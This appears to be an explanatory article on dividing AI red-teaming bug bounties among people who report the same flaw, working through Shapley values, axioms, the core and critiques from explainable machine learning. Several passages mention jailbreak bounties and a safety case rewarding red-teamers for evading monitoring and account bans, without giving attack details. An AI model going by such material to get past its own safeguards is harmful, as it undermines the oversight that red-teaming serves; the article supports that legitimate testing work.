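# Splitting bug bounties by Shapley value when red-teamers find the same flaws

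## How bounties are paid and what the Shapley value is

A bug bounty is money that a company pays an outsider for reporting a flaw in its products. Companies have run bounty programmes since the early 2000s. Google paid out $17 million in 2025, more than double what it paid four years earlier, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Its biggest single payment, $605,000 in 2022, went to a researcher who found a major vulnerability in Android. Companies pay only for results, so someone who searches for a month and finds nothing gets no money.

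AI developers now use bounties as one way to organise red-teaming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines red-teaming as a systematic search by dedicated people or teams for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. In AI this often means looking for inputs that make a model behave badly. A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is a single attack strategy that does so on every question in a test set. In 2025 Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in safety classifiers that the company had not yet deployed publicly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer five biosafety questions from a clean chat without setting off moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) made this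 a standing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000.

The Shapley value is one rule for dividing a reward when several red-teamers report the same flaw. It comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups can achieve together and how they might share the proceeds. Most existing bounty programmes use a much simpler method.

### Who gets the money for a duplicate

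A finding is one distinct flaw, counted once however many people report it. A duplicate is a valid report of a finding that someone else has also reported. Platforms that run bounties for other companies use "duplicate" more narrowly, for the later report only, as in HackerOne's *Duplicate Reports*. Deciding whether two reports describe the same flaw takes some judgement. The test in Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* is whether fixing the first removes any need to fix the second.

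Duplicates appear to be getting more common. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a software developer who handles reports to the Linux kernel's security list. The list received two or three reports a week two years earlier, but by April 2026 it received five to ten a day, most of them correct. There were also cases every day of two people finding the same bug, which Tarreau says never happened before. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* reports that Linus Torvalds, the kernel's lead maintainer, complained in May of "different people finding the same things with the same tools", referring to AI systems. The kernel list is not a bounty programme, but similar overlap seems likely wherever many people use similar tools on the same target.

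Usually, the first person to report a flaw receives the whole bounty. Anthropic's public HackerOne policy, in its version of 7 May 2026, states that "we only award the first report that was received", provided that the company can fully reproduce the flaw from it. Under the same policy, Anthropic pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities that stem from one underlying issue. The policy covers only infrastructure and code. Red-teamers send jailbreaks to a separate email address, and the HackerOne policy sets no rule for duplicates among them.

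OpenAI applied the first-only rule to jailbreaks in its April programme, which offered $25,000 for "the first true universal jailbreak" to clear all five questions and smaller awards, at the company's discretion, for partial wins. Bugcrowd has much the same rule for ordinary software flaws. Only the first researcher to report a vulnerability qualifies for cash under Bugcrowd's *Earning Cash Rewards*, and an issue that the company already knew about and had entered on the platform counts as already reported. Later reporters get only reputation points, 10 for a critical bug compared with the first reporter's 40, and none for a moderate one.

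This rule is easy to run because it needs little more than a timestamp and a check that the flaw is real. But it can be harsh. Google's *Duplicates* acknowledges that a researcher may lose weeks of work to someone who reported the same bug days, hours, minutes or, in one case, seconds earlier.

A small example shows what is at stake. Three red-teamers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, test the same model, and between them they turn up three findings:

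- F1, worth $12,000 to the company. All three found it.
- F2, worth $6,000. Ana and Ben found it.
- F3, worth $4,000. Only Chloe found it.

Suppose Ben files both of his reports an hour before Ana files hers, and Chloe files last. Under the first-report rule, Ben receives $18,000, Chloe receives $4,000 for F3, and Ana receives nothing, although her reports contain exactly what Ben's do. If Ana had filed before Ben, she would have received the $18,000 and he would have received nothing.

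### Coalitions and marginal contributions

The Shapley value is based on what each person adds rather than on who came first. Let N be the set of all the red-teamers. A coalition is any subset S of N, such as {Ana, Chloe} or {Ben}. Its members need not have worked together or even have heard of each other. The value function v assigns each coalition the worth, in money, of what its members would have delivered without the other red-teamers, with v(∅) = 0 for the empty coalition.

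Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes v(S) as what a coalition can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. In a market or a negotiation, that number may be hard to determine because outsiders can make threats. It is easier here because Ben can't change which flaws Ana and Chloe have found. Shapley's account also requires a "money" that players can pass freely among themselves and that measures everyone's gains on one scale. A cash bounty meets that condition about as well as anything does.

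In the example a coalition is worth the total of the distinct findings that its members hold, and a second copy of a finding adds nothing. That gives:

- v({Ana}) = v({Ben}) = $18,000, from F1 and F2
- v({Chloe}) = $16,000, from F1 and F3
- v({Ana, Ben}) = $18,000, because their findings coincide
- v({Ana, Chloe}) = v({Ben, Chloe}) = $22,000
- v(N) = $22,000

The marginal contribution of red-teamer i to a coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the rise in v when i joins. Ana's marginal contribution depends on who is already in the coalition. It is $18,000 if nobody is and zero if Ben is. If only Chloe is, it is $6,000, since Chloe already has F1.

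Leave-one-out payments, which give each person the amount by which v(N) would fall without them, do not generally add up to v(N). *The Shapley Value*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the example of a group that produces 1 when everybody takes part and 0 when anybody is missing. Each member's departure reduces output by 1, so a group of five would be owed 5 out of a total of 1. When findings overlap, the payments can total too little. Without Chloe the company loses F3, so her payment is $4,000. Losing only Ana or only Ben would lose no findings, so each of them gets nothing. The three payments total $4,000, and $18,000 worth of valid findings goes unpaid.

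Shapley's solution was to favour no particular position in the queue. Let the group assemble one person at a time, record what each adds on arrival, and average over every order in which they might have arrived. Three people can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Ana adds | Ben adds | Chloe adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Chloe | $18,000 | $0 | $4,000 | $22,000 |
| Ana, Chloe, Ben | $18,000 | $0 | $4,000 | $22,000 |
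| Ben, Ana, Chloe | $0 | $18,000 | $4,000 | $22,000 |
| Ben, Chloe, Ana | $0 | $18,000 | $4,000 | $22,000 |
| Chloe, Ana, Ben | $6,000 | $0 | $16,000 | $22,000 |
| Chloe, Ben, Ana | $0 | $6,000 | $16,000 | $22,000 |
| Average | $7,000 | $7,000 | $8,000 | $22,000 |

In the fifth row, Chloe arrives first and brings F1 and F3, worth $16,000 in total. Ana comes next with F1 and F2, but Chloe has already brought F1, so Ana adds only $6,000. Ben comes last and adds nothing, because the others have already brought every flaw he found. Each row also shows what the first-report rule would pay if the three had filed their reports in that order, so the Shapley value is each person's average payment under that rule when every order is equally likely.

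The averages in the last row are the Shapley values. Chloe's is higher than Ana's and Ben's, even though her findings alone are worth less than theirs, $16,000 against $18,000. Nobody else has one of her findings, so she gets the full $4,000 for it in every row.

### The formula and the axioms

Listing orders becomes hopeless quickly. Ten red-teamers can arrive in 3,628,800 ways. But red-teamer i's marginal contribution depends only on who is already there, not on the sequence in which they came, so one can group the orders by the coalition S that i walks in on. With n red-teamers in all, the Shapley value of i is

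φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of people in S. The factorials do the counting: the people in S can arrive in |S|! orders before i, the remaining n − |S| − 1 people can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! orders afterwards, and n! is the number of orders altogether. For ten red-teamers this leaves 512 terms per person.

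Ana arrives first with probability 1/3 and adds $18,000. She arrives after only Ben with probability 1/6 and adds nothing, after only Chloe with probability 1/6 and adds $6,000, and last with probability 1/3 and adds nothing. Her Shapley value is $6,000 + $0 + $1,000 + $0 = $7,000, as in the table.

Averaging over orders sounds like a reasonable compromise, but one could think of others, such as splitting v(N) equally or in proportion to what each person's findings are worth alone. The case for this particular average rests on a theorem that Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, published in 1953. Shapley set down a few conditions, or axioms, that a rule for sharing should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. The modern version has four:

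- Efficiency. The payments add up to exactly what the whole group is worth: Σ φᵢ(v) = v(N), summing over everyone in N. The word is a technical one, and it carries no claim that anybody spent their effort well.
- Symmetry. If i and j add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, they receive the same: when v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for all such S, φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v). Ana and Ben are such a pair, and the first-report rule treats them differently.
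- Null player. Someone who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing: when v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, φᵢ(v) = 0. A red-teamer whose reports are all invalid is a null player.
- Additivity. The payment in the sum of two games is the sum of the payments in each: φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w). If the same people take part in two contests, whose worths simply add, it makes no difference whether the company settles them separately or together.

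The original paper had three axioms, which Sobolev sets out in *Shapley value*. The first implies both efficiency and zero pay for null players. It says that if a group T accounts for all the value in a game, meaning that v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for every coalition S, then the payments to the members of T must add up to v(T). Applied to the group of all players, this is efficiency. If one person is a null player, the group of everyone else also accounts for all the value. Both groups must receive the same total, so the null player gets zero. The original paper also stated symmetry slightly differently, requiring that relabelling the players not change what anyone gets. Driessen (1991), in *A Survey of Consistency Properties in Cooperative Game Theory*, points out that this is a stronger demand than equal pay for interchangeable players, though either version is enough for the theorem.

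Only one rule satisfies all these conditions. The argument starts from very simple games, in which a coalition earns a fixed sum if it includes every member of some chosen group and earns nothing otherwise. Players outside the group are null players and get zero. The group's members are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency fixes the size of those shares. Any other game is a sum of these simple games, some of them with a minus sign, so additivity determines its payments from theirs. Driessen calls additivity the most essential of the axioms for this reason.

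Neyman (1989) proved in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that the axioms single out the Shapley value even when they are imposed only on the game at hand, the smaller games that result from leaving some players out, and sums and differences of these. For a bounty, the smaller games are hypothetical versions of the same contest with fewer red-teamers. The result answers much of the objection that a company cares only about its own bounty, not about how a rule behaves across every conceivable game.

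None of this explains why someone should be paid for work that another person has fully matched. Shapley considered a version of this puzzle in the 1967 paper, using a market for gloves. Each trader owns one glove, either right-hand or left-hand. A pair sells for $1, and a single glove is worthless. If there are two right-hand gloves and one left-hand glove, either owner of a right-hand glove could leave and the remaining traders could still make a pair. Competition would drive the price of right-hand gloves to zero, but the Shapley value gives each of their owners about 17 cents and the owner of the left-hand glove about 67 cents. Shapley explained this in terms of bargaining power. Traders who own the more plentiful kind of glove might agree to keep some off the market, and the value gives them some credit for being able to do so.

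That explanation fits Ana and Ben badly. They did not bargain with anyone, and the company already has their reports. If both had withheld their reports, the company would have lost only F2, worth $6,000, which is less than half of the $14,000 the formula awards them together. If only one had, it would have lost nothing. This leaves open in what sense each of them has earned $7,000.

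## Whether the axioms hold when findings overlap

Ana's $7,000 is a third of F1, which three people found, plus half of F2, which two people found. The four axioms lead to exactly these shares. The Shapley value provably satisfies them for every value function, so they hold however much the findings overlap. Efficiency, for example, holds because the amounts that people add in any order of arrival total v(N), even if several of those amounts are zero. But when findings overlap, the axioms guarantee a red-teamer less than their names suggest.

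Shapley's 1953 theorem covered superadditive games, in which two coalitions with no members in common are worth at least as much together as apart (v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T)). Duplicate findings violate that condition, since Ana and Ben are worth $18,000 each but still only $18,000 together. Dubey (1975), in *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, gave a new proof that covers all games, including this one.

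### Splitting one finding, then all of them

Take a single finding worth w that n red-teamers reported. (In the general formula n counted everyone in the contest; from here on it counts the finders of one flaw.) Treat the finding as a small game of its own. A coalition is worth w if it includes at least one finder and nothing if it includes none. The payments then follow in three steps:

1. Someone who did not find the flaw adds nothing to any coalition. Non-finders are therefore null players and receive zero.
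2. Any two finders add the same amount to a coalition that contains neither of them: w if it has no other finder, and zero if it has one. By symmetry, all the finders receive the same.
3. The whole group is worth w, so by efficiency the payments add up to w.

Each finder therefore receives w/n. Averaging over all orders of arrival gives the same answer, because the first finder to arrive adds the whole w and each of the n finders is equally likely to be first.

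A game in which a coalition is worth the total value of the distinct findings its members hold is a coverage game. It is the sum of these small games, one for each finding, so additivity lets us add up the payments:

φᵢ(v) = Σ w_f / n_f

where the sum runs over the findings f that red-teamer i reported, w_f is what finding f is worth, and n_f is the number of people who found it. For the three red-teamers:

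| Finding | Worth | Finders | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | $12,000 | 3 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| F2 | $6,000 | 2 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
| F3 | $4,000 | 1 | $0 | $0 | $4,000 |
| Total | $22,000 | | $7,000 | $7,000 | $8,000 |

These are the same averages that the six orders of arrival gave, but they take much less work to calculate. The company needs only the worth of each finding and the number of people who reported it, so it doesn't have to list coalitions.

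The same structure appears in cost sharing. In *Equitable Solutions in Game Representations and the Shapley Value*, Dubey (2018) imagines people who each need certain facilities, each with a fixed cost regardless of how many people use it. Dubey put the problem to high school students, fashion designers, actors, businessmen and politicians who knew no game theory, and reports that they all split each facility's cost equally among its users, as the Shapley value does. Dubey also proves that any game can be represented this way if some facilities may have negative costs, and that every representation of the same game leads to the same payments. So if the company recorded F1 as two findings worth $6,000 each, with the same three finders for both, nobody's payment would change.

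### The same formula for museum passes

Museums that sell a joint pass face a similar problem, since they have to divide a single payment from a visitor who goes to only some of them. Ginsburgh and Zang (2003), in *The Museum Pass Game and its Value*, showed that the Shapley value divides the income from each pass equally among the museums its holder visited. Replacing visitors with findings and museums with red-teamers gives the w/n rule.

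Their value function, though, counts the pass holders who went only to museums in the coalition. For a bounty, the same rule would value a coalition by the findings that nobody outside it reported, which comes to nothing for Ana or Ben alone, $6,000 for the two together, and $4,000 for Chloe. This is the amount the company would lose if coalition S left, v(N) − v(N \ S), and game theorists call it the dual of v. The two games have the same Shapley value, because what someone adds in one game equals what they add in the other when everyone arrives in the reverse order, and the Shapley value averages over all orders. The payments are therefore the same whether the company starts from what each group brought or from what it would have lost without them.

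Ginsburgh and Zang also explain why they would not divide the money in proportion to visits. If one more visitor bought a pass and used it at only one museum, most of the extra income would usually go to museums that visitor never entered.

*"The Museum Pass Game and its Value" Revisited* argues for modelling the pass as a bankruptcy problem, in which people's claims add up to more than there is to share. The bounty could be modelled the same way, with claims of $18,000, $18,000 and $16,000 against $22,000. Dividing in proportion to the claims would give Ana and Ben about $7,600 each and Chloe about $6,800. But this has much the same defect as counting visits. If F3 were worth $8,000 instead of $4,000, the Shapley value would give Chloe all of the extra $4,000. Proportional division would give her only about $2,500 of it, and Ana and Ben would each gain about $740 from a flaw that neither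 of them found.

Béal and Solal (2009) give one set of natural-looking axioms for museum passes that leads to the Shapley value and another that leads to equal division. Equal division would pay each of the three red-teamers about $7,333. It would also pay a full share to a fourth person whose reports were all invalid, which seems hard to defend in a contest that many people can enter. Still, since both sets of axioms look natural, the case for either rule depends on how well its axioms suit a bounty in practice.

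### What the axioms leave open

Suppose Ana spent three weeks finding F1 and F2 and wrote reports that engineers could act on immediately, while Ben found both in an afternoon and sent two lines about each. They still receive $7,000 each, because symmetry depends only on what each person adds to v. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (2008) states that the players' marginal contributions completely determine the payments. Hours of work and timestamps don't affect those contributions.

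A company that cares about report quality could put a price on it and include it in v, so that a coalition with Ana's report of F1 is worth more than one with only Ben's. Ana and Ben would then no longer add the same amounts, and symmetry would not require equal pay. Ginsburgh and Zang mention another option for museums, a weighted Shapley value that accounts for factors such as collection size or distance from the city centre. A bounty could similarly use weights for speed or care, but this would give up symmetry.

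Efficiency fixes the total payout at v(N), which is $22,000, but it does not entitle anyone to their stand-alone value, which is what their findings would be worth if nobody else had taken part. The three stand-alone values add up to $52,000. The $30,000 difference comes from counting F1 three times and F2 twice, instead of once each. In a coverage game nobody can receive more than their stand-alone value, and anyone who shares a finding of any worth receives less.

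Ana worked for three weeks, but the total would still be $22,000 without her because Ben and Chloe had all three findings between them.

Ana is still not a null player, because she adds something to any coalition without Ben. In a coverage game, the only null players are people with no valid finding of any worth, since anyone else adds something when they arrive first. The null player axiom therefore protects the company from paying for invalid reports, but not from paying for reports that turned out to be unnecessary.

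A company that wanted that protection could use leave-one-out payments, which in a coverage game come to the total worth of the findings that each person alone reported. They differ widely from the other two measures:

| | Stand-alone value | Shapley value | Leave-one-out payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $18,000 | $7,000 | $0 |
| Ben | $18,000 | $7,000 | $0 |
| Chloe | $16,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
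| Total | $52,000 | $22,000 | $4,000 |

A red-teamer's Shapley value always lies between their leave-one-out payment and their stand-alone value because coverage games are submodular, meaning that a newcomer adds no more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. This holds because the larger coalition already has every finding the smaller one has. A red-teamer's stand-alone value is therefore the most they can add to any coalition, and their leave-one-out payment is the least. The Shapley value averages what they add across all coalitions, including these two extremes.

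Under leave-one-out payments, a red-teamer's pay depends heavily on who else takes part. If Ben had not taken part, Ana's leave-one-out payment would have been $6,000 instead of zero for the same reports. Her Shapley value would also have risen, from $7,000 to $12,000, but she would have received something either way.

Additivity is the axiom that people most often question. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) quote Osborne and Rubinstein, who call it "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms listed in their game theory textbook. Kumar and colleagues also show what can happen without additivity in a game like this one, using a rule that satisfies the remaining axioms by giving null players nothing and dividing v(N) equally among everyone else. Under that rule, Ana, Ben and Chloe would get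 $7,333 each, and Chloe would share the money for F3 with Ana and Ben, who didn't find it. Additivity prevents this because it requires the company to treat F3 as a separate game, in which Ana and Ben are null players.

The w/n shortcut depends on the worths of findings adding up. If two flaws are harmless separately but dangerous in combination, v is no longer a sum over findings, and the company cannot settle each finding by dividing its worth by the number of finders. The axioms and the general formula still apply, but someone has to work out what each coalition is worth.

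### Stability and the empty core

Game theorists often judge a split by whether any group would do better to leave and keep what it can produce alone. The core is the set of splits that give no group a reason to leave. A split is in the core when the payments add up to v(N) and every coalition S receives at least v(S) in total.

In the example, no split does this. Ana and Ben would each have to receive at least $18,000, or $36,000 together, but there is only $22,000. The core is therefore empty, and changing the payment rule would not help. The core is empty in every coverage game where more than one person reports the same finding with positive value, because the stand-alone values then total more than v(N).

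A more general test gives the same answer. *On the Nonemptiness of the Core* (2026) restates a theorem that Bondareva and Shapley proved separately in the 1960s, which says that a game has a non-empty core exactly when it is balanced. Roughly, a game is balanced if people could never produce more than v(N) in total by dividing their time among several coalitions, with each coalition earning its worth in proportion to the time it had. Here, if each red-teamer spends all their time alone, the three coalitions are worth $52,000 together, which is more than v(N).

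An empty core is probably less serious for a bounty than it sounds. Ana's $18,000 is what her findings would be worth to a company that had heard from nobody else. She can't create that situation by leaving, since the company would still have Ben's reports and no reason to make her a better offer. Her claim to $18,000 would carry more weight if another buyer were willing to pay that much, but v does not measure outside offers. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, note that players in submodular games may have no incentive to form the full group, but that in many applications the rules put them in it anyway. A bounty programme is similar, because the company decides to pool everyone's reports.

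The Shapley split does well under another notion of stability, the anti-core. *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games* (2024) defines it by reversing the core's inequality, so that the payments add up to v(N) and every coalition S receives *at most* v(S). This is the usual notion when v measures costs. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (2016) describes the anti-core as the set of stable allocations for that case, and cites Shapley's result that a submodular game always has such an allocation. For example, if several towns share a water system, no group of them should pay more than it would cost to build its own.

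For a bounty, the condition means that no group receives more than its findings would be worth alone. Ana and Ben together receive $14,000 for findings worth $18,000, and Ana and Chloe receive $15,000 for findings worth $22,000. The condition always holds in a coverage game because a coalition's members are paid only for findings that at least one of them made, and never more than the full worth of each finding.

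The condition also means that if everyone outside S receives at most v(N \ S), then S must receive at least v(N) − v(N \ S), which is what the company would lose if S left. That minimum is $6,000 for Ana and Ben, who together receive $14,000, and $4,000 for Chloe, who receives $8,000. So the split is in the core of the dual game, which Ginsburgh and Zang used. They point out that the Shapley value is always in the core of their museum game.

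This reassures the company and, to a lesser extent, red-teamers who hold findings that nobody else has. But it does not favour the Shapley value over current practice. The first-report rule passes the same test, since a group can't be first to more findings than it has. When Ben files first and receives $18,000, he gets exactly his stand-alone value. Ana gets nothing, which still passes because the company would lose nothing without her. The two rules differ in symmetry, so a company that thinks Ana and Ben should receive equal amounts for equal findings has a reason to prefer the Shapley value.

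### The objection from machine learning

Much of the recent criticism of the Shapley value comes from people who use it to explain machine-learning models. The players are then the model's inputs, or features, such as an applicant's income and postcode in a loan-scoring model. The value function measures how much of a prediction, or of the model's accuracy, a set of features accounts for. Many users read a feature's Shapley value as its importance. Features often carry the same information, just as red-teamers often have the same findings, and critics argue that Shapley values are misleading when this happens.

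Kumar and colleagues consider a model with two features, A and B, and add a third, C, which is an exact copy of B. The copy adds no information, but it changes the values of both A and B. With two features, A's value is half of what it adds when it comes first plus half of what it adds after B. With C included, A comes before both B and C only a third of the time, so the weights become one third and two thirds. The results therefore depend on which features the analyst counts as players.

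This criticism applies fully to payments. If only Ben and Chloe had taken part, Ben would have received $12,000 and Chloe $10,000. When Ana joins with the same findings as Ben, Chloe's payment drops to $8,000, although her own work and the total are unchanged. Ana and Ben now receive $14,000 between them, $2,000 more than Ben would have received without Ana. An analyst at least chooses which features count as players, whereas anyone can add a player to an open bounty by creating an account.

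Kumar and colleagues discuss a remedy that Frye and others proposed for features. It averages only over the orders in which causes come before their effects, so a feature that merely copies an earlier one receives nothing. This gives up symmetry and requires knowing which feature came from which. The closest equivalent for a bounty would be to allow only the order in which people filed their reports, which is the first-report rule.

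Shapley values have also been criticized as a way to choose which features to keep. *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021) gives simple counterexamples in which the axioms hinder this choice. *MinShap* (2026) describes a chain of three features in which the first influences the second, the second influences the third, and only the third directly influences the outcome. Once the third feature is known, the other two add no information about the outcome, but they still receive positive Shapley values because they are informative when the third is missing. The paper adds that even ranking features by their Shapley values will not generally find the best subset.

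A company would make the same mistake if it used past payments to decide whom to invite back. If F3 were worth only $1,000, Ana and Ben would still receive $7,000 each, and Chloe would receive $5,000. A company with room for two people that picked the highest earners would choose Ana and Ben, whose findings are worth $18,000 together. Choosing Chloe and either of the others would have brought in findings worth $19,000. The payments may be reasonable as payments, but they don't show how much value the company would lose without each person.

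Some critics think such cases discredit the whole approach. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed", partly because they can give weight to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) also objects that irrelevant features may receive non-zero importance. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers the obvious defence that Shapley values and relevance are different measures by arguing that it is then hard to see what the values could mean that would not mislead the people relying on them. It also points out that supporters had justified the method by saying features with no influence receive zero.

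The defence seems much stronger for bounties. A payment only has to measure what the company owes under its rules, and the company can announce in advance that matched findings still earn a share. *Feature Importance* (2023) asks what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, and in a bounty it would mean a payment of $7.20. The same paper doubts that importance should be additive when features interact, and Kumar and colleagues say that the sum of two games has no especially clear meaning for models. But when a company fixes separate flaws and pays for each, the sum is the total it owes.

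Kumar and colleagues also borrow an example from philosophy about beetles that grow long wings at certain temperatures if they carry either of two mutations. Since either mutation is enough, neither is necessary, and people tend to find the temperature a better explanation. On this view, it is a mistake to divide the credit among all three. Ana and Ben are like the two mutations, so naming either of them would be a poor explanation of why the company learned about F2. But the bounty can only go to people, so the company still has to decide whether to pay one of them, pay both, or keep the $6,000.

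The last objection is about which coalitions should count. *Feature Importance* asks why axioms for a statistical model should refer to every smaller model. *Explainability is NOT a Game* suggests that Shapley values mislead because they average over some sets of features that should be excluded, though it accepts that every coalition is admissible in ordinary game theory. That seems right for independent red-teamers, because any subset of them might have been the only participants. It is wrong when one report depends on another. If Ben copied his reports from Ana, he would have delivered nothing without her, so setting v({Ben}) at $18,000 is an error.

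## What a set of reports is worth

All the payments so far depend on three prices ($12,000, $6,000 and $4,000) and on the assumption that a coalition is worth the total price of its distinct findings. These numbers are inputs to the Shapley formula, and the split would satisfy the four axioms with any others.

Diehl and Wilson (2025) argue in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* that the axioms behind a family of payment rules, including the Shapley value, have practical legitimacy only if the people affected agree on how to define and score the hypothetical outcomes in the value function v. They write about payment for training data, but a bounty has the same problem.

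### What v has to satisfy

A coalition with no members must be worth zero. In every order of arrival, people's contributions add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the payments would not add up to v(N) if v(∅) were anything else. This condition holds automatically when worth is based on a list of findings, but it may not hold when worth is a test score. If a model already blocks 20% of the test attacks before anyone reports anything, no red-teamer earned that 20%, and the company should subtract it from every coalition's score.

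Flaws that the company already knew about need the same treatment. Let K be the set of known flaws when the contest opens, F(S) the flaws that members of S reported, and W the worth of any set of flaws. Then

v(S) = W(K ∪ F(S)) − W(K)

If F1 was already in K, the total falls to $10,000, of which Ana and Ben receive $3,000 each and Chloe $4,000. The company could instead count itself as a fourth finder of F1 and keep a quarter of the $12,000. The red-teamers would then receive more, but the company would be paying $9,000 for a flaw it already knew about. Either way, it needs a dated record of K, because red-teamers otherwise can't check what it already knew.

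The formula also needs a value for every coalition, including groups that never existed. With n people, it gives the same total weight, 1/n, to each size of coalition a person might join. In a 20-person contest, 5% of the weight in each person's payment is therefore on what they would have delivered alone. Diehl and Wilson found that one software package for data valuation ignores coalitions of fewer than five by default, whatever the data. That default would affect a quarter of the weight in a 20-person contest.

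The number of accounts should not affect v. If Ana files her two reports again from a second account, a coalition that includes both accounts should be worth exactly what it was worth with one. Han and colleagues call this property replication redundancy and assume it throughout their analysis. It constrains only v, so the Shapley value can still pay Ana more in total for two accounts than for one.

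Finally, the company has to fix v before the reports arrive. Otherwise it could read the reports and pick a reasonable-looking v that favours the people it prefers. Diehl and Wilson measured how much the choice of v can change the payments. On five datasets, they varied v only for coalitions with less than a tenth of the data, leaving the value of the full dataset unchanged. In a dataset about credit, the median data point's payment differed between the best and worst choice by about five times the average payment, and for some points the difference was about fifteen times the average. They also show that finding a favourable v takes little more computation than working out the payments under each candidate. Even an honest company has no principled way to defend one choice over the others. Announcing v in advance doesn't solve that, but it at least lets red-teamers decide whether to take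 part on those terms.

Publishing the payments afterwards is no substitute for publishing v itself. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) points out that one can add whole families of functions to v without changing anyone's Shapley value, so a red-teamer who sees only the payments cannot work out which v produced them.

### Putting a price on each finding

The simplest way to value a coalition's reports is to price each distinct finding by its severity and add up the prices. Each of the n finders of a flaw priced at w then gets w/n. Many bounty programmes already have a price list that the company could use. In OpenAI's separate programme for security flaws, for example, exceptional critical findings can now earn up to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

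However, a price list shows what a company is willing to pay for a flaw, which may be far from what the flaw would have cost it. In *Incentive-Based Software Security*, Rass and Pinzger (2023) use insurance data to estimate that an example company would lose between $52,260 and $223,400 from a medium flaw, and between $2.1 million and $15.6 million from a critical one. They stress that these figures are only indicative. Even if a Shapley split is calculated to the dollar, the prices it is based on may be uncertain by a factor of about four for a medium flaw and seven for a critical one.

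Severity also leaves out how likely the harm was. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues argue that the value of a report depends on the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw before the company could find and fix it. Some flaws would not have led to an attack even without a report, because the company's own staff would have caught them in time or no attacker would have found them. On this view the price of a finding is w = p × h, where h is the harm from an attack and p is the chance that one would have happened without the report. F1's $12,000 might be a 10% chance of losing $120,000, and F3's $4,000 a 1% chance of losing $400,000. Ranking by severity alone would put F3 above F1, even though F3's price is lower.

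Estimating p is hard. Atefi and colleagues use the rate of rediscovery, the share of flaws that a second person reported independently. They collected 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and 6,066 for Firefox. The rate was between 4% and 12%, depending on the browser and on whether the flaw was in a stable release or a development version. This is only a rough guide to p, because it averages over thousands of flaws and measures rediscovery by bug hunters, while attackers tended to exploit different types of flaw from the ones that outside hunters reported.

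Duplicates in the contest are also evidence about p. If all three red-teamers found F1, an attacker would probably have found it more easily than F3. The company could announce a formula that raises p with the number of finders, and apply the resulting price to every coalition. A commonly found flaw would then have a higher price, shared among more people. But fake duplicates would also raise the price, which violates the requirement that accounts make no difference.

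*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a similar measure for AI developers. It recommends giving red-teamers an incentive to maximise their contribution to the developer's estimate of risk by getting past all of the safeguards together, including monitoring and account bans. A jailbreak that works once before the developer bans the account would count for less than one that keeps working.

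None of these candidates distinguishes a careful report from a careless one. Suppose Ana's report of F2 is worth the full $6,000, while Ben's is vague and would have been worth only $4,000 without hers. If the company works from the best report it has, a coalition is worth

v(S) = Σ max uᵢ_f

where the sum runs over findings, the maximum is over the members i of S, and uᵢ_f is the worth of i's report on finding f, or zero if i did not report it. This is the facility location function, which Han and colleagues use as their motivating example. The name comes from the problem of choosing sites for hospitals or depots when each customer will use the best site that is open. Findings take the place of customers here, and red-teamers take the place of sites.

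Ana adds $6,000 if she arrives before Ben and $2,000 if she arrives after him. Ben adds $4,000 if he arrives first and nothing if he arrives second. Averaging over the two orders gives them Shapley values for F2 of $4,000 and $2,000. Dividing the worth into layers gives the same result. Ana and Ben both supplied the first $4,000, so they split it equally, and Ana gets the last $2,000 because only she supplied it. The same method works with more finders. If the reports on F1 were worth $12,000 from Ana, $9,000 from Ben and $6,000 from Chloe, the three would receive $6,500, $3,500 and $2,000.

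This method requires someone to grade every report, and it assumes that the weaker report adds nothing to the better one. If Ben's vague report named an affected system that Ana had missed, the two reports together would be worth more than $6,000.

A second report may also be useful as confirmation. If a finding is worth w with one finder and w + s with two or more, the first finder to arrive adds w and the second adds s, so two finders receive (w + s)/2 each. With a bonus of $1,000 on F2, Ana and Ben would receive $3,500 each.

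*Security Incentivization* (Rass, Pinzger and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason for such a bonus. It allows both findings to count when two automated scanners flag the same problem in a program, because a problem that several scanners detect may be more severe or easier to fix. The case for a bonus is weaker when the company can reproduce a flaw from the first report, since the second report then adds little information. The bonus also makes v depend on how many people report a flaw, so Ana could confirm her own finding from a second account and collect the extra $1,000. A company that pays s would have to check that the second finder is someone else.

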